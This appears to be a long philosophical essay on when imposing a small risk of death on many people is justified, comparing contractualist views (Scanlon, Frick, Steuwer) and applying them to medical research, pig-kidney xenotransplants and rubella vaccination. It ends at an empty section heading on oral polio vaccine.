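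An earlier Jotwell review of Oberdiek's 2012 article on the subject raised a different problem. If someone secretly fires a revolver at you over dinner and the chamber is empty, you have the same options a moment later as you had before. Thomas Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021), also argues against treating a risk as a harm in its own right.

Oberdiek is a contractualist, so he permits risks that can be justified to each person. It is hard to justify a risky practice to people who gain nothing from it, such as Amish farmers who refuse to use cars. Oberdiek answers that we should consider all activities with similar risks and benefits together. Even the farmers benefit from a general freedom to do things that are about as risky as driving.

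Nozick discusses a related proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death. Nozick points out that a child who dies from such a risk never benefits from being allowed to impose similar risks on others.

A government could use Oberdiek's argument to tell the million that, although they gain nothing from this technology, they gain from living in a society that lets people impose small risks. This works if the rule permits imposing a 1 in 100,000 risk on one person, but much less well if it permits activities that will probably kill about ten strangers, since farmers and drivers hardly ever need permission for anything like that. Simons worries that when Oberdiek groups activities together, he may be adding up gains and losses across people, which he rejects elsewhere.

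### Used as a means or endangered as a side effect

Suppose a man goes for a drive every Sunday and exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a 1 in a million chance of death. He would get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun. McCarthy uses this pair of cases, which Nozick and Thomson also discuss, because most people would allow the drive and forbid the game, although the risk and the pleasure are equal. He suggests that the difference lies in what the man intends, since endangering Jones is the point of the game but only a foreseen side effect of the drive.

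Smith doubts this. Suppose someone offers the man toast if he fires one of the 100,000 revolvers at his neighbour. He wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, yet firing for toast is hardly better than firing for fun. Now suppose he makes toast he doesn't want, purely to impose a tiny risk on the neighbour. His motive is nasty, but it would be absurd to punish him or break his fingers to stop him.

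These examples count against relying on motives alone, but they don't rule out a more practical test, which is whether the plan would work just as well without the people it puts at risk. If the invented technology would save the same 40 people after the million had moved away, it endangers the million as a side effect. If engineers can make it work only by studying the injuries it causes, the exposure is part of the plan, and the million are unwilling experimental subjects. The Bravo test would have worked as well with no one on Rongelap, but the doctors who later studied the islanders needed them there.

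The government's defence depends on whether the danger is a side effect or a means to the benefit. If it is a side effect, officials can say that they would gladly remove it, and the million people at risk can ask whether they have tried, for example by evacuating people, fitting filters or building somewhere else. If the danger is a means, making people safe would destroy the benefit, so the government has no reason to look for a safer way. Many people also think that using someone without their consent needs a far stronger justification than endangering them as a side effect, perhaps stronger than any total benefit could provide.

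But a danger isn't acceptable just because it is a side effect. Foot's rescuers in the jeep gain nothing from the presence of the person trapped on the road, yet they still may not drive over that person. The invented policy is easier to justify than driving the jeep because nobody knows who will die and each person's risk is small, but both would be equally true if the million were experimental subjects.

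### Why everyone can't have a veto

Consent would remove most of these difficulties. If all million people agreed and had a fair understanding of the danger, the government would violate no one's right, whichever account of the right is correct. Doctors ask for each patient's consent before operating, so it seems natural to ask for the consent of everyone a dangerous project would put at risk.

A patient who refuses an operation mainly affects themselves, but a resident who refuses a power station decides for everyone, because the builders can't expose the neighbours to its smoke and leave that resident out. If the project needs each person's consent, each person has a veto. Even if each of the million people in the invented case had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree is about 1 in 22,000. Some would refuse because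 they distrust the developer, and others because they hope to be paid for changing their minds. Small children and people not yet born couldn't answer.

McCarthy adds that it is often hard to know who will bear a risk. He thinks someone with a good enough reason to infringe a right should normally ask first, but needn't when asking would be unduly difficult. This is sensible for a man who needs a drug from an absent neighbour, but more worrying as a rule for large projects, because the more people a developer endangered, the less it would need to ask them.

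A government can replace unanimity with a majority vote or a decision by elected representatives, and either may make the policy fairer. But the people who voted against it have not consented, any more than a patient consents to surgery when other patients approve of it. Staying put is not consent either if moving would mean giving up a home and a job.

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning one that holds unless something more important overrides it. This seems to be the strongest right against risk that people can have if they are to live near each other. It puts the burden of proof on the government, so the million don't have to show that the policy is a bad bet. "It saves more people than it kills" gives the 40 a reason to want the policy, but the million could accept that it is true and still ask why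 they should be the ones to bear the risk.

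## Can the risk be justified to each person who bears it?

T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks we owe a justification to each person who bears the risk. He set out his version of contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its test, which doesn't require a vote, is whether anyone would have a good enough reason to reject a principle allowing the act, given what the alternatives would do to other people.

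The invented policy relies on the principle that a government may expose people to a small risk of death if it expects the policy to save more lives than it ends. To test this principle, we compare the person it burdens most with the person who would be burdened most if governments had to refuse such policies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, I can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening me if every alternative would burden someone else more. We therefore reject the principle that leaves someone with the strongest complaint.

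People can complain only on their own behalf, so nobody can strengthen a complaint by pointing out that thousands of others share it. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room and suffering agonising electric shocks. Engineers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and hardly anyone thinks he should have to wait, even though the annoyance of enough viewers would outweigh his pain if we added it up.

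Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, uses the example of a family to explain the refusal to add up different people's gains and losses. A parent may put a child through an arduous treatment if the child will be better off in the end. The decision is harder if treating one child means hardship for a healthy sibling, because no one gets both the hardship and the benefit. The invented policy would be a good bet for a single person who stood to lose 10 of something and gain 20, but under it the million bear the losses and other people get the gains.

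Comparing complaints one at a time seems to give the wrong answer about the lifeboat crew who can reach either one swimmer or five. Each of the six will die if not rescued, so their complaints are equally strong, and perhaps the crew should toss a coin. Scanlon replies that one of the five could object to the coin. It would be fair if there were one swimmer on each side, so using it here treats the other four as if they weren't there. On this argument, which some contractualists dispute, the number of people on each side can break a tie between equal complaints but can't outweigh a stronger one.

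Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, still holds that morality depends on what we can justify to others, though he now sees "serious problems" in his original formulation. He also explains why he tests principles instead of single acts. If a polluter shortens your life by less than a minute, you have little to complain about, but a principle that lets everyone do so might shorten it by years. Scanlon allows these losses to be added together because they all fall on one person. This reasoning helps with the hundred developers who each impose a risk just below some threshold, since each of the million people can object to a principle that permits all hundred.

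### Shared risks and one-sided risks

Contractualists generally want to allow risks that everyone runs for everyone's benefit. The encyclopedia entry describes Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits every day from his own and other people's driving, until a careful driver accidentally kills him. Bob lost more from driving than he gained, but before the accident his prospects were better in a city with cars than in one without them. Other residents could offer him that as a reason for allowing driving.

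*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) discusses a starker case by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines, and there is capacity to make only one. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and otherwise does nothing, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick thinks we should make Vaccine 2, because a child choosing for herself would sensibly take a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to avoid certain paralysis, and adding other children in the same position doesn't set their interests against hers.

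Suppose falling debris from a plane kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with air travel. Even before the accident, the flights exposed him to a small risk and gave him no benefit he recognised, so the reasoning that justifies the vaccine to each child does not justify the flights to him.

Scanlon, Frick and Aaron James, another contractualist, all try to allow risks like Bob's without allowing a society to sacrifice some people for the rest. They want to exclude, for example, a lottery that picks a few unwilling people for painful and dangerous medical experiments so that everyone else gets better medicine. A contractualist can object that the victims lose far more than any one patient gains. But this doesn't give every net loser a veto, because a risk-bearer's complaint has to be stronger than the complaints on the other side. The people whom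 the invented technology might save would lose their lives without it, so their complaint is much stronger than that of airline passengers, who would lose only convenience if planes had to avoid Jeb's farm.

### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint someone has when facing a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Those who take the ex ante view discount the loss by its probability, while those who take the ex post view hold that whoever dies can object to death itself. Scanlon defended the ex post view in 1998 but had moved to the ex ante view by 2013. James (2012) also recommends the ex ante view in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*.

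The usual objection to the ex post view is that it forbids too much. If a city allows driving, somebody will die, and that person's complaint is stronger than any driver's complaint about having to walk. Scanlon originally answered that people may run such risks if they take reasonable precautions. But whoever dies could object that the precautions should have been stricter. Elizabeth Ashford concluded that Scanlon's theory would justify removing a remote risk of death to a few people even if doing so severely impoverished the lives of millions. In Frick's case, an ex post contractualist would apparently have to choose Vaccine 1 and paralyse a leg of every child, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child on crutches.

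Critics of the ex ante view often cite a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it and be maimed. Only you can clear the mine, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of it. On the ex ante view, each therefore has a complaint a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is a mistake, because we know that someone will be maimed, and not knowing who is no reason to give that person's injury a hundredth of its weight. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, likewise argues that the ex ante view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept.

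Frick replies by going back to the child who chooses for herself. If she takes Vaccine 2 and dies, she was unlucky, but nobody wronged her. Frick argues that a child who dies in the crowd of a million has no complaint either. Her case differs only in that some other child would have died if she hadn't, and that isn't a fact about how anyone treated her. This is convincing when every child wants the gamble, but less so in the minefield, where the labourers run the risk so that you can stay warm.

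The medical lottery is a problem for the ex ante view too, since everybody's prospects improve before the draw. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage. After the draw, a doctor has to experiment on a particular woman who is begging to be let go, and her earlier chances of being chosen do not justify this to her. The same test explains why many people accept one of Frances Kamm's ambulance policies and reject the other. They would let ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed, but they would not forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road because the delay would kill five patients inside.

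If doctors could tell after five years which people the invented technology was slowly poisoning, officials could no longer tell those people that their risk was only 1 in 100,000. Officials would then have to stop the exposure or move those people away, even if the original decision was justified.

### How many people share the benefit?

On the ex ante view, each of the million people put at risk has a complaint measured by their 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The strength of the opposing complaints depends on how many people might benefit. If *N* people have an equal chance of being among the 20 expected to be saved, each person's chance is 20/*N*, which equals the 1 in 100,000 risk when *N* is 2 million.

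| People who might benefit | Each person's chance of being saved by the policy | Compared with a risk-bearer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 2 | 50,000 times as large |
| 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | Twice as large |
| 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | Equal |
| 4 million | 1 in 200,000 | Half as large |
| 100 million | 1 in 5 million | A fiftieth as large |

The policy passes if the technology treats a disease that threatens a small group, but fails if the disease could strike anyone in a large country, even though the policy would cause the same number of deaths and save the same number of lives in both cases.

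The number of risk-bearers matters in the same way. If a policy causes *D* expected deaths among *M* people and saves *B* expected lives among *N* others, it passes when *B*/*N* is greater than *D*/*M*. A policy expected to save 20 lives and cause 10 deaths passes only if it has fewer than twice as many possible beneficiaries as risk-bearers. A developer whose policy fails could make it pass by spreading the same 10 expected deaths over more people, much as a polluter can get below a risk threshold by building a taller chimney.

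The comparison can even favour a policy that kills more people than it saves. Suppose the technology would certainly save one known patient but cause ten expected deaths among the million. Each of the million bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, so the patient has 100,000 times as much at stake as any of them. A contractualist could say that harming people needs more justification than failing to help them, but to reject the policy, they would have to say it needs about 100,000 times as much.

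In Frick's example, a mine owner can either rescue Gareth, a trapped miner who will otherwise die, or spend the money on safety and cut the risk of death for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Gareth's claim is about fifty times as strong as any other miner's, and Frick thinks the owner should rescue him, although the safety work would be expected to save two people. But if there were a million other miners, the safety work would save 20,000 lives and Gareth's claim would still be the strongest. Frick concludes that we would owe Gareth a rescue but should, all things considered, save the 20,000. This is sensible, but it means that being able to justify an act to each person doesn't always settle what to do.

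For an ex post contractualist, the number of people who share the benefit doesn't matter, because a person who dies has an equally strong complaint however many others were at risk. If the technology works, about 10 people die under the policy and 40 die without it. Their individual complaints are equally strong, so the larger group takes priority, which favors the policy. If the technology doesn't work, about 10 people die under the policy and nobody has a complaint against forgoing it.

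The government has to decide before it knows which will happen. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should discount the complaint of the worst-off person, whoever that turns out to be, by the chance that anyone ends up in that position. It is 99.995% certain that at least one of the million will die, so that person's complaint has very nearly the full weight of a complaint against death. Each of the 40 has a complaint only about half as strong, because the technology may fail. Comparing the complaints one at a time therefore rules out the policy, and would still rule it out if the technology had an even chance of saving 4,000 people. If success were certain, the complaints would again be tied and the policy would be allowed.

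### Is it a defect that the answer depends on *N*?

It can seem reasonable that the answer depends on how widely people share the benefit. Someone who would gain a 1 in 5 million chance of being saved has little to complain about if the government refuses to expose a stranger to a risk fifty times as large for them. Doctors and rescuers generally help a person in grave danger before people whose chances they could improve only very slightly.

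But *N* can change without any change in who will live or die. Suppose that 100 million people might get the disease, and then a new blood test shows which 40 of them will. Before the test, a risk-bearer had the strongest complaint. Afterwards, each of the 40 has a complaint 50,000 times as strong as a risk-bearer's. A government could therefore order the test if it wanted to approve the technology, or decline to run it if it wanted to reject the technology. When *N* is large only because nobody has found out who will get the disease, its effect on the answer does seem to be a defect.

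On the ex post view, whether a risk is justified can depend on how many people a single decision covers. Steuwer imagines a pollutant in California's groundwater that will cause each of 40 million residents to lose a little finger. A chemical would neutralise it, but gives each resident an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. If the state releases the chemical, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies, which on the ex post view grounds a much stronger complaint than the loss of a finger. If Santa Barbara County decides for its own 450,000 residents, the chance that somebody dies is only about 1%, and the complaint may be weaker than one about a lost finger. Every county could then be justified in releasing the chemical even though the state would not be, while each resident would face the same risk and get the same benefit either way.

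### The doomed and the unlucky

Steuwer's own view avoids the problem of the blood test because he would discount a complaint only for real chance, not for our ignorance of facts that are already settled.

Steuwer compares two ways of stopping a plague from a comet. In each case, the alternative would cost a Florida man, Bob Johnson, his leg. The first way is to release dust over California that kills the one resident with a particular genetic predisposition. The second is to place all 40 million Californians under a giant roulette wheel that kills one of them at random by dropping a ball. As far as anyone knows, each Californian's risk is 1 in 40 million either way. But the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die if officials release the dust, so Steuwer gives that person's complaint the full weight of a death and would let Bob lose his leg instead. With the wheel,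 no particular person is certain to die and everyone is very likely to survive, so he would spare Bob's leg.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, though the writer who told the story could not vouch for it. Only one pilot in four survived his missions there. Under another plan, half the pilots would have flown out with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. Twice as many would have lived, but the plan was rejected. Steuwer thinks the plan was objectionable because it would have sent some pilots to certain death, and that it would have been just as bad if neither the pilots nor their commanders had known which planes carried the extra bombs.

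In the invented case, much would then depend on how the technology kills. Suppose it kills about ten people who carry a rare gene and harms no one else. Each of the ten has a full complaint of death, which is stronger than the half complaint of a patient who is already certain to get the disease. If the technology instead kills through random mutations, each of the million people has a complaint worth 1 in 100,000, and the same patient's complaint is 50,000 times as strong. The blood test no longer matters, because the patients were already certain to get the disease before they took it.

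This assumes that the 50% chance of success is also a matter of real chance. If chemistry already determines whether the technology will work, the figure only reflects what people don't know, and officials can't tell how strong the patients' complaints are. It is also hard to believe that the justification depends so much on biology. Steuwer's reason is that an unlucky victim could have escaped, whereas a doomed one never could. That difference is real, but most people would want the same protection from a hidden gene as from a random mutation, and either would kill about ten people.

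### Objecting to the death and to the risk

Lenman keeps the ex post viewpoint but changes what people may object to. Looking back, the person harmed should consider the act as the agent could have understood it beforehand. The driver who killed Bob was careful and ran a tiny risk, so Bob's complaint can only be about someone driving that way. This lets contractualists permit driving while still addressing their justification to the person who died. James doubts that this works within an ex post theory, because what the driver could have known is only one consideration, and Bob can set his own death against it.

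Suikkanen would let people object both to the harm they suffer and to the risk they faced. In an example he takes from Lenman, one man plays Russian roulette on another. The victim can object to the danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and if it does, he can also object to being shot. Since both complaints belong to one person, a contractualist may add them together.

Under Vaccine 1, a child can complain about a paralysed leg and about having faced certain paralysis. Under Vaccine 2, a child who dies can complain about death and about having faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of it. Death is worse than paralysis, but certain paralysis is a more serious risk than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. If the difference in risk outweighs the difference in harm, the total complaint is stronger under Vaccine 1, and we can choose Vaccine 2.

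Suikkanen points out that some version of his theory fits any judgment about these cases, because the weight of a risk can be set higher or lower. He regards this as an advantage, since nobody can refute the theory with a counterexample. But it also means that we have to know the right answer before we can choose the weight that produces it. It is also odd to count the certainty of losing the use of a leg as a burden in addition to the loss itself.

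His view also makes *N* matter again. If the invented technology works, someone who dies because of the policy and someone who dies without it have equally strong complaints about dying. Their complaints then differ only in the risks they lived under, which were 1 in 100,000 for the first and 20/*N* for the second, so his view supports the policy if fewer than 2 million people share the benefit. Suikkanen's examples don't show what to do when, as here, nobody knows whether the benefit will arrive.

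### Adding up complaints of similar size

Comparing people's complaints one at a time gives strange answers even when no risk is involved. In a case by Derek Parfit, we can either let a woman called Blue live to 70 instead of 30, or give her and a million other people five extra years each, so that they live to 35. Blue would lose far more than anyone else if we chose the five years, so she has the strongest complaint. But most people would find it hard to give up five million years of life to give one person another 35.

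Limited aggregation would let the million people add up their claims if five years is close enough to what Blue stands to lose, but the football fans' combined claims still could not outweigh Jones's. In the invented case, suppose that claims may be added when they are at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one. On the ex ante view, the policy then passes if at most 20 million people share the benefit, because the total of 20 lives can be weighed against the total of 10. With one more beneficiary, each claim falls just below a tenth and none counts, so limited aggregation has only moved the cutoff from 2 million to 20 million.

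It helps the ex post view more. Half a complaint of death is surely close enough to a whole one for the complaints of the 40 to be added together. They total 20, against 10 on the other side, so the policy passes however many people had a chance of being among the 40.

But that result depends on the million facing separate risks. Suppose the technology instead carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all of them together. The expected number of deaths is still ten, but as in Curran's example of an AI catastrophe, every complaint is now far too weak to count against half a death. The policy failed when it was almost certain to kill a few people, but it now passes easily, even without limited aggregation, because it will probably kill nobody. Under a theory meant to protect individuals, a small chance of killing a million people together would therefore be much easier to justify than about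 ten separate deaths.

Steuwer raises this problem with a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing every Californian. He argues that an ex post contractualist can't both discount complaints by their probability and treat this gas like the roulette wheel, which also kills one person on average. One solution would be to add up the Californians' tiny complaints, but this could also let the viewers' combined complaints outweigh Jones's, since a 1 in 40 million chance of death may be no worse for a person than missing fifteen minutes of a match.

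A contractualist might reply that a risk of death, however small, differs in kind from annoyance. Steuwer answers that the ex ante view could then count small risks of death in the same way, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring the ex post view. Another difficulty is that people accept a tiny risk of death to go and buy a coffee, so they evidently think avoiding some risks of death matters less than having a coffee.

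### Fried's charge

Fried thinks contractualists can't find a stable position between the two views. The ex post view forbids too much, and when people share the chances of gain and loss evenly, the ex ante view leads to the same conclusions as the cost-benefit analysis that contractualists set out to oppose. If she is right, we can manage risk only by making the trade-offs between people that contractualists reject.

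Fried recognises that we sometimes know that gains and losses are uneven, but she regards these cases as exceptions because we usually lack the information to single people out. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* similarly objects that serious problems confine the ex ante view to a few stylised cases.

In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) replies that such cases are common and are the ones contractualists care about most. When everyone can expect to gain, nobody is being sacrificed, so contractualists need not be embarrassed to agree with cost-benefit analysts. The two disagree when officials can identify people who will probably lose. His example is drilling for shale gas. He owns too little land for a gas company to pay him for drilling rights, but the drilling could still pollute his water. He could reasonably object to it even if it brought large gains overall.

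This would change what a regulator does. A stronger well casing costs more and leaks less often. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the money that investors and customers save on a cheaper casing can outweigh the added danger to the neighbours. A regulator following Morgan-Knapp's approach would leave out those savings, because the neighbours don't receive them, and would therefore usually demand a safer well. She would also have to identify who has the most to lose and the least to gain, which total costs and benefits don't show. Morgan-Knapp would allow a risky activity only if nobody can expect to lose from it, though companies could meet this condition partly by compensating those who would otherwise lose.

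Morgan-Knapp has a good answer to the claim that expected losers are rare or hard to find. Officials know who lives beside a waste site or under a flight path, and the planners of the Bravo test knew there were people on Rongelap. These are real cases, and a regulator who looks only at totals would miss something that matters to the people in them.

But his rule goes further than Scanlon's test because it gives each expected loser a veto, whereas Scanlon would first ask how refusing the activity affects everyone else. This difference matters little in the shale gas case, where no customer loses much by paying slightly more for fuel, but it matters a great deal if 40 patients will die without the invented technology. Scanlon also holds that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Accepting a 1 in 100,000 risk to give a dying person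 an even chance of life looks like a slight sacrifice, since people take larger risks for recreation.

If the same benefit is spread thinly over 100 million healthy people, each of the million people put at risk can object that they are being asked to risk more than any one beneficiary stands to gain. That is a good objection to make to a single beneficiary, but it is harder to make to all of them together, because the policy is expected to save twice as many lives as it takes.

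## What does medicine allow when one person bears the risk and another benefits?

Doctors have had to write rules for this situation because much medical research puts one person at risk to learn something that will help another. A healthy volunteer in an early drug trial may suffer side effects and has no illness for the drug to cure. If the drug works, it will benefit patients who take it years later.

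### Gift or duty?

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969) that medical progress is an optional goal. Cancer and heart disease kill people every year, but a society can survive those deaths, as societies always have. Jonas thought that forcing people into experiments to get cures sooner would harm a society more than the deaths do. He wrote that we owe our descendants a planet we haven't plundered, but that they "do not have a right to new miracle cures".

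He made an exception for emergencies such as a raging epidemic, when a society is trying to survive rather than improve. At other times, researchers had to find volunteers. He wanted them to start with themselves and others who understood the work and shared its aims, and to turn last to the poor and the captive.

Jonas was reasoning about societies, but a society's survival is little comfort to a patient with cancer. Harris (2005), in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, starts from the patient. He argues that we ought to prevent serious harm to others when we can do so at reasonable cost to ourselves, and that medical research prevents a great deal of it. He also argues that it is unfair to accept the benefits of research and refuse to contribute, since nearly everyone alive has benefited from vaccines and other treatments that exist because earlier people took part in research.

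Harris compares taking part in a medical trial with jury service. British courts can call almost any adult, keep them for months and fine those who don't turn up, because the justice system would break down without jurors. He thinks fairness is probably enough to justify compulsion in research too, though he would not use compulsion as a first resort.

On this argument, a government could tell the million people in the invented case that although they gain nothing from the new technology, they have gained from older ones that endangered somebody else. But jurors give up time rather than face a chance of death, and a debt to past volunteers doesn't obviously entitle a government to make people take risks for future patients. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris, accepts that research is an important social good but holds that he has shown less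 than he claims. An imperfect duty, like the duty to give to charity, leaves people free to decide when and how to fulfil it. Someone who gives blood or money could then refuse a drug trial without doing wrong.

### Rules for people who enrol

The official rules follow Jonas on consent. Under the World Medical Association's code for research, the Declaration of Helsinki (revised in October 2024), the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the people in a study. Adults able to consent must do so freely and with a proper understanding of the study, and they may withdraw at any time. Even with consent, the importance of the research must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants. Researchers may count benefits to other people with the disease as part of that importance.

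Harris objects to the priority that an earlier version gave to participants. He argues that enrolling in a trial can't give anyone a stronger claim than the patients the trial is meant to help, who are just as vulnerable. Participants and patients do matter equally, but researchers impose risks on participants and not on the patients who are waiting. If harming is worse than failing to help, participants need a kind of protection that waiting patients do not.

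The Declaration gives no figure for how far the importance of a study must outweigh its risks. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* proposes that reviewers compare expected health effects as a ratio. The invented policy has an even chance of saving the 40, so its ratio would be 20 expected lives saved to 10 expected deaths, or 2 to 1. Segal and Wendler (2024) point out in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that regulations around the world set no upper limit on the risk to a consenting adult, yet most review committees think some risks are too high. The usual explanation is that terrible injuries would damage public trust in research. Segal and Wendler find this inadequate because it would permit the same risks whenever the public was unlikely to hear of them.

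Children can't consent, so their parents decide for them and the rules limit the risk. A study that offers a child no direct benefit must generally involve no more than minimal risk, as *Deploying triple artemisinin-based combination therapy (TACT) for malaria treatment in Africa* explains. American regulations define this as no more than the risk of daily life or of a routine examination. They allow slightly more risk in research on a condition the child already has, and require a special federal review for anything riskier.

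Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, considers four proposed limits on risk, including the risks of family life and of charitable activities, and defends only the risks of daily life. Parents let children climb trees and ride in cars because a child kept perfectly safe would miss too much. Binik argues that it is reasonable to accept such risks in order to be able to lead a meaningful life.

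A limit of this kind would do little to stop the invented policy. An average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on the road each month, so a reviewer might well call a one-time risk that size minimal. If 200 children in a trial each faced that risk, the chance that one of them would die would be about 1 in 500. If a million people faced it, about ten would die. The rules limit each child's risk, and they keep the number of deaths low only because trials are small.

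### People who never enrolled

In 2016, while the Zika virus was spreading through the Americas, scientists proposed infecting healthy volunteers with it to speed up work on a vaccine. Zika can severely damage the brain of a fetus, and a volunteer might pass it on through sex or a mosquito bite to someone who didn't know about the study.

The ethics boards that approve American trials are responsible for protecting participants, not outsiders. In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, the bioethicist Seema Shah said that "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that American regulations neither set a specific limit on the risk to people outside a study nor require their consent. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, a review of guidelines and scholarship, finds that bystanders receive little or no consideration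 in some and more protection than participants in others.

It seems odd to give bystanders, who never agreed to the risk, less protection than participants, who did. One defence is that researchers use participants to get their results, whereas the trial would work just as well if every bystander stayed healthy. This may explain why researchers don't need every bystander's consent, a requirement that would give everyone in the city a veto, but it doesn't explain why the risk to bystanders should go uncounted.

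An expert panel on the Zika proposal, chaired by Shah, concluded that researchers would have to reduce the risk to bystanders to "near-zero", because bystanders could not know about it, guard against it or consent to it. Researchers might do this by keeping volunteers in hotel rooms while infectious or by working where mosquitoes that spread Zika don't live. According to The Hastings Center, the panel thought a trial could be justifiable in principle but not at that time. Field trials of vaccines were already in preparation, and it wasn't clear that infecting volunteers would bring a vaccine much sooner. A team at Johns Hopkins University later ran a small study of this kind.

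The panel therefore measured the benefit by what the risky study would add to work already under way. The invented policy could also fail this test if a safer project might save some of the same 40 people. The panel didn't define "near-zero" with a number. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) proposed that funding agencies look out for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and send those studies to independent reviewers who would publish their opinion.

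### Pig kidneys

Surgeons have begun transplanting kidneys from gene-edited pigs because many patients die waiting for a human organ. The drugs that stop the body from rejecting the kidney also weaken its defences against infection. A pig virus might adapt to the patient and then spread to other people, so an FDA guideline lists infection of close contacts and the general public among the main dangers. The agency recommends keeping records for 50 years, according to the Federal Register, because viruses such as HIV can lie hidden for a long time.

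The first clinical trial of gene-edited pig kidneys, EXPAND, began in 2025. NYU Langone Health's *First gene edited pig kidney transplant clinical trial begins* reports that surgeons wait twelve weeks between the first and second transplants, and that an independent committee reviews the first six before anyone else receives a kidney. Doctors will check recipients for animal infections for life. Northwestern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review Meeting Minutes* (2025) state that hospital staff who touch the kidney must also agree to join a surveillance programme for pig diseases.

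Families take on burdens as well. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* explains that American guidance advises xenotransplant recipients, and contacts repeatedly exposed to their blood or saliva, not to donate blood or tissue. Doctors should counsel these contacts about the danger, but the operation doesn't depend on their agreement. How closely to monitor them is less settled. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) includes long-term monitoring of close contacts in its infection group's work, but that group suggests testing them only if they have symptoms or the recipient is infected.

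The results so far are reassuring. Hawthorne and colleagues report no sign that carefully screened pigs have infected recipients or their contacts. Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant* describes a man who lived for 271 days on a pig kidney without dialysis, and in whom doctors detected no pig disease. But even if none of the first six patients in EXPAND catches a pig virus, the true infection rate could still be nearly 40% by the usual statistical standard. Earlier trials with pig tissue reduce this uncertainty, but only for the viruses that researchers know to look for.

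Lifelong monitoring of people who receive animal organs conflicts with their right to leave a study at any time. Some bioethicists argue that if the danger to the public is great enough to justify taking that right away, it may be too early to do the transplants. Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, answers that the conflict disappears in practice, because all transplant patients need lifelong care and anyone who stopped taking the anti-rejection drugs would lose the organ and die, and so would no longer endanger others.

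This works better for hearts than for kidneys. One of NYU Langone's patients went back to dialysis after surgeons removed her pig kidney, and the man in Boston now has a human one. Removing the organ doesn't necessarily end the need for monitoring. A former recipient can therefore live without the pig kidney and still be a possible source of infection. Because that person is free to stop the tests, the public depends on their willingness to keep coming back.

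### Vaccinating boys against rubella

Rubella is usually mild in children, but a woman who catches it early in pregnancy may have a baby who is deaf, nearly blind or born with a damaged heart. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that an epidemic in 1964 and 1965 left about 20,000 American babies with such defects. Boys will never be pregnant, so vaccinating them mainly protects other people's future children.

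From 1970 Britain offered the rubella vaccine to schoolgirls but not boys, so the virus kept circulating and still infected women the programme had missed. Births of babies affected by rubella fell from about 50 a year in the early 1970s to about 20 in the late 1980s. In 1988 Britain began to vaccinate young children of both sexes. The United States had done so since 1969, and by 2004 rubella had stopped spreading there.

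The combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella poses a small risk to a boy who receives it. It causes a seizure from fever in about 1 child in 3,000 to 4,000, usually without lasting harm. In about 1 child in 30,000, it causes a temporary shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Rubella itself causes the same shortage in about 1 case in 3,000, so considering only platelet shortages, a boy is safer with the vaccine if his chance of catching rubella without it is above 1 in 10.

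Nearly every boy in 1969 met that condition. Because the vaccine has been so successful, an American boy today almost certainly wouldn't catch rubella even if he weren't vaccinated, so considering that disease alone, vaccination probably does him more harm than good. But the same injection protects him against measles, which is far more dangerous, and he benefits from other boys' vaccinations.

The benefit to later children isn't guaranteed, either. In Greece, doctors gave the rubella vaccine to fewer than half of children for many years. This slowed the virus enough that many girls grew up without catching it, but didn't stop it. After an epidemic in 1993, doctors confirmed congenital rubella in 25 babies.

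### Oral polio vaccine

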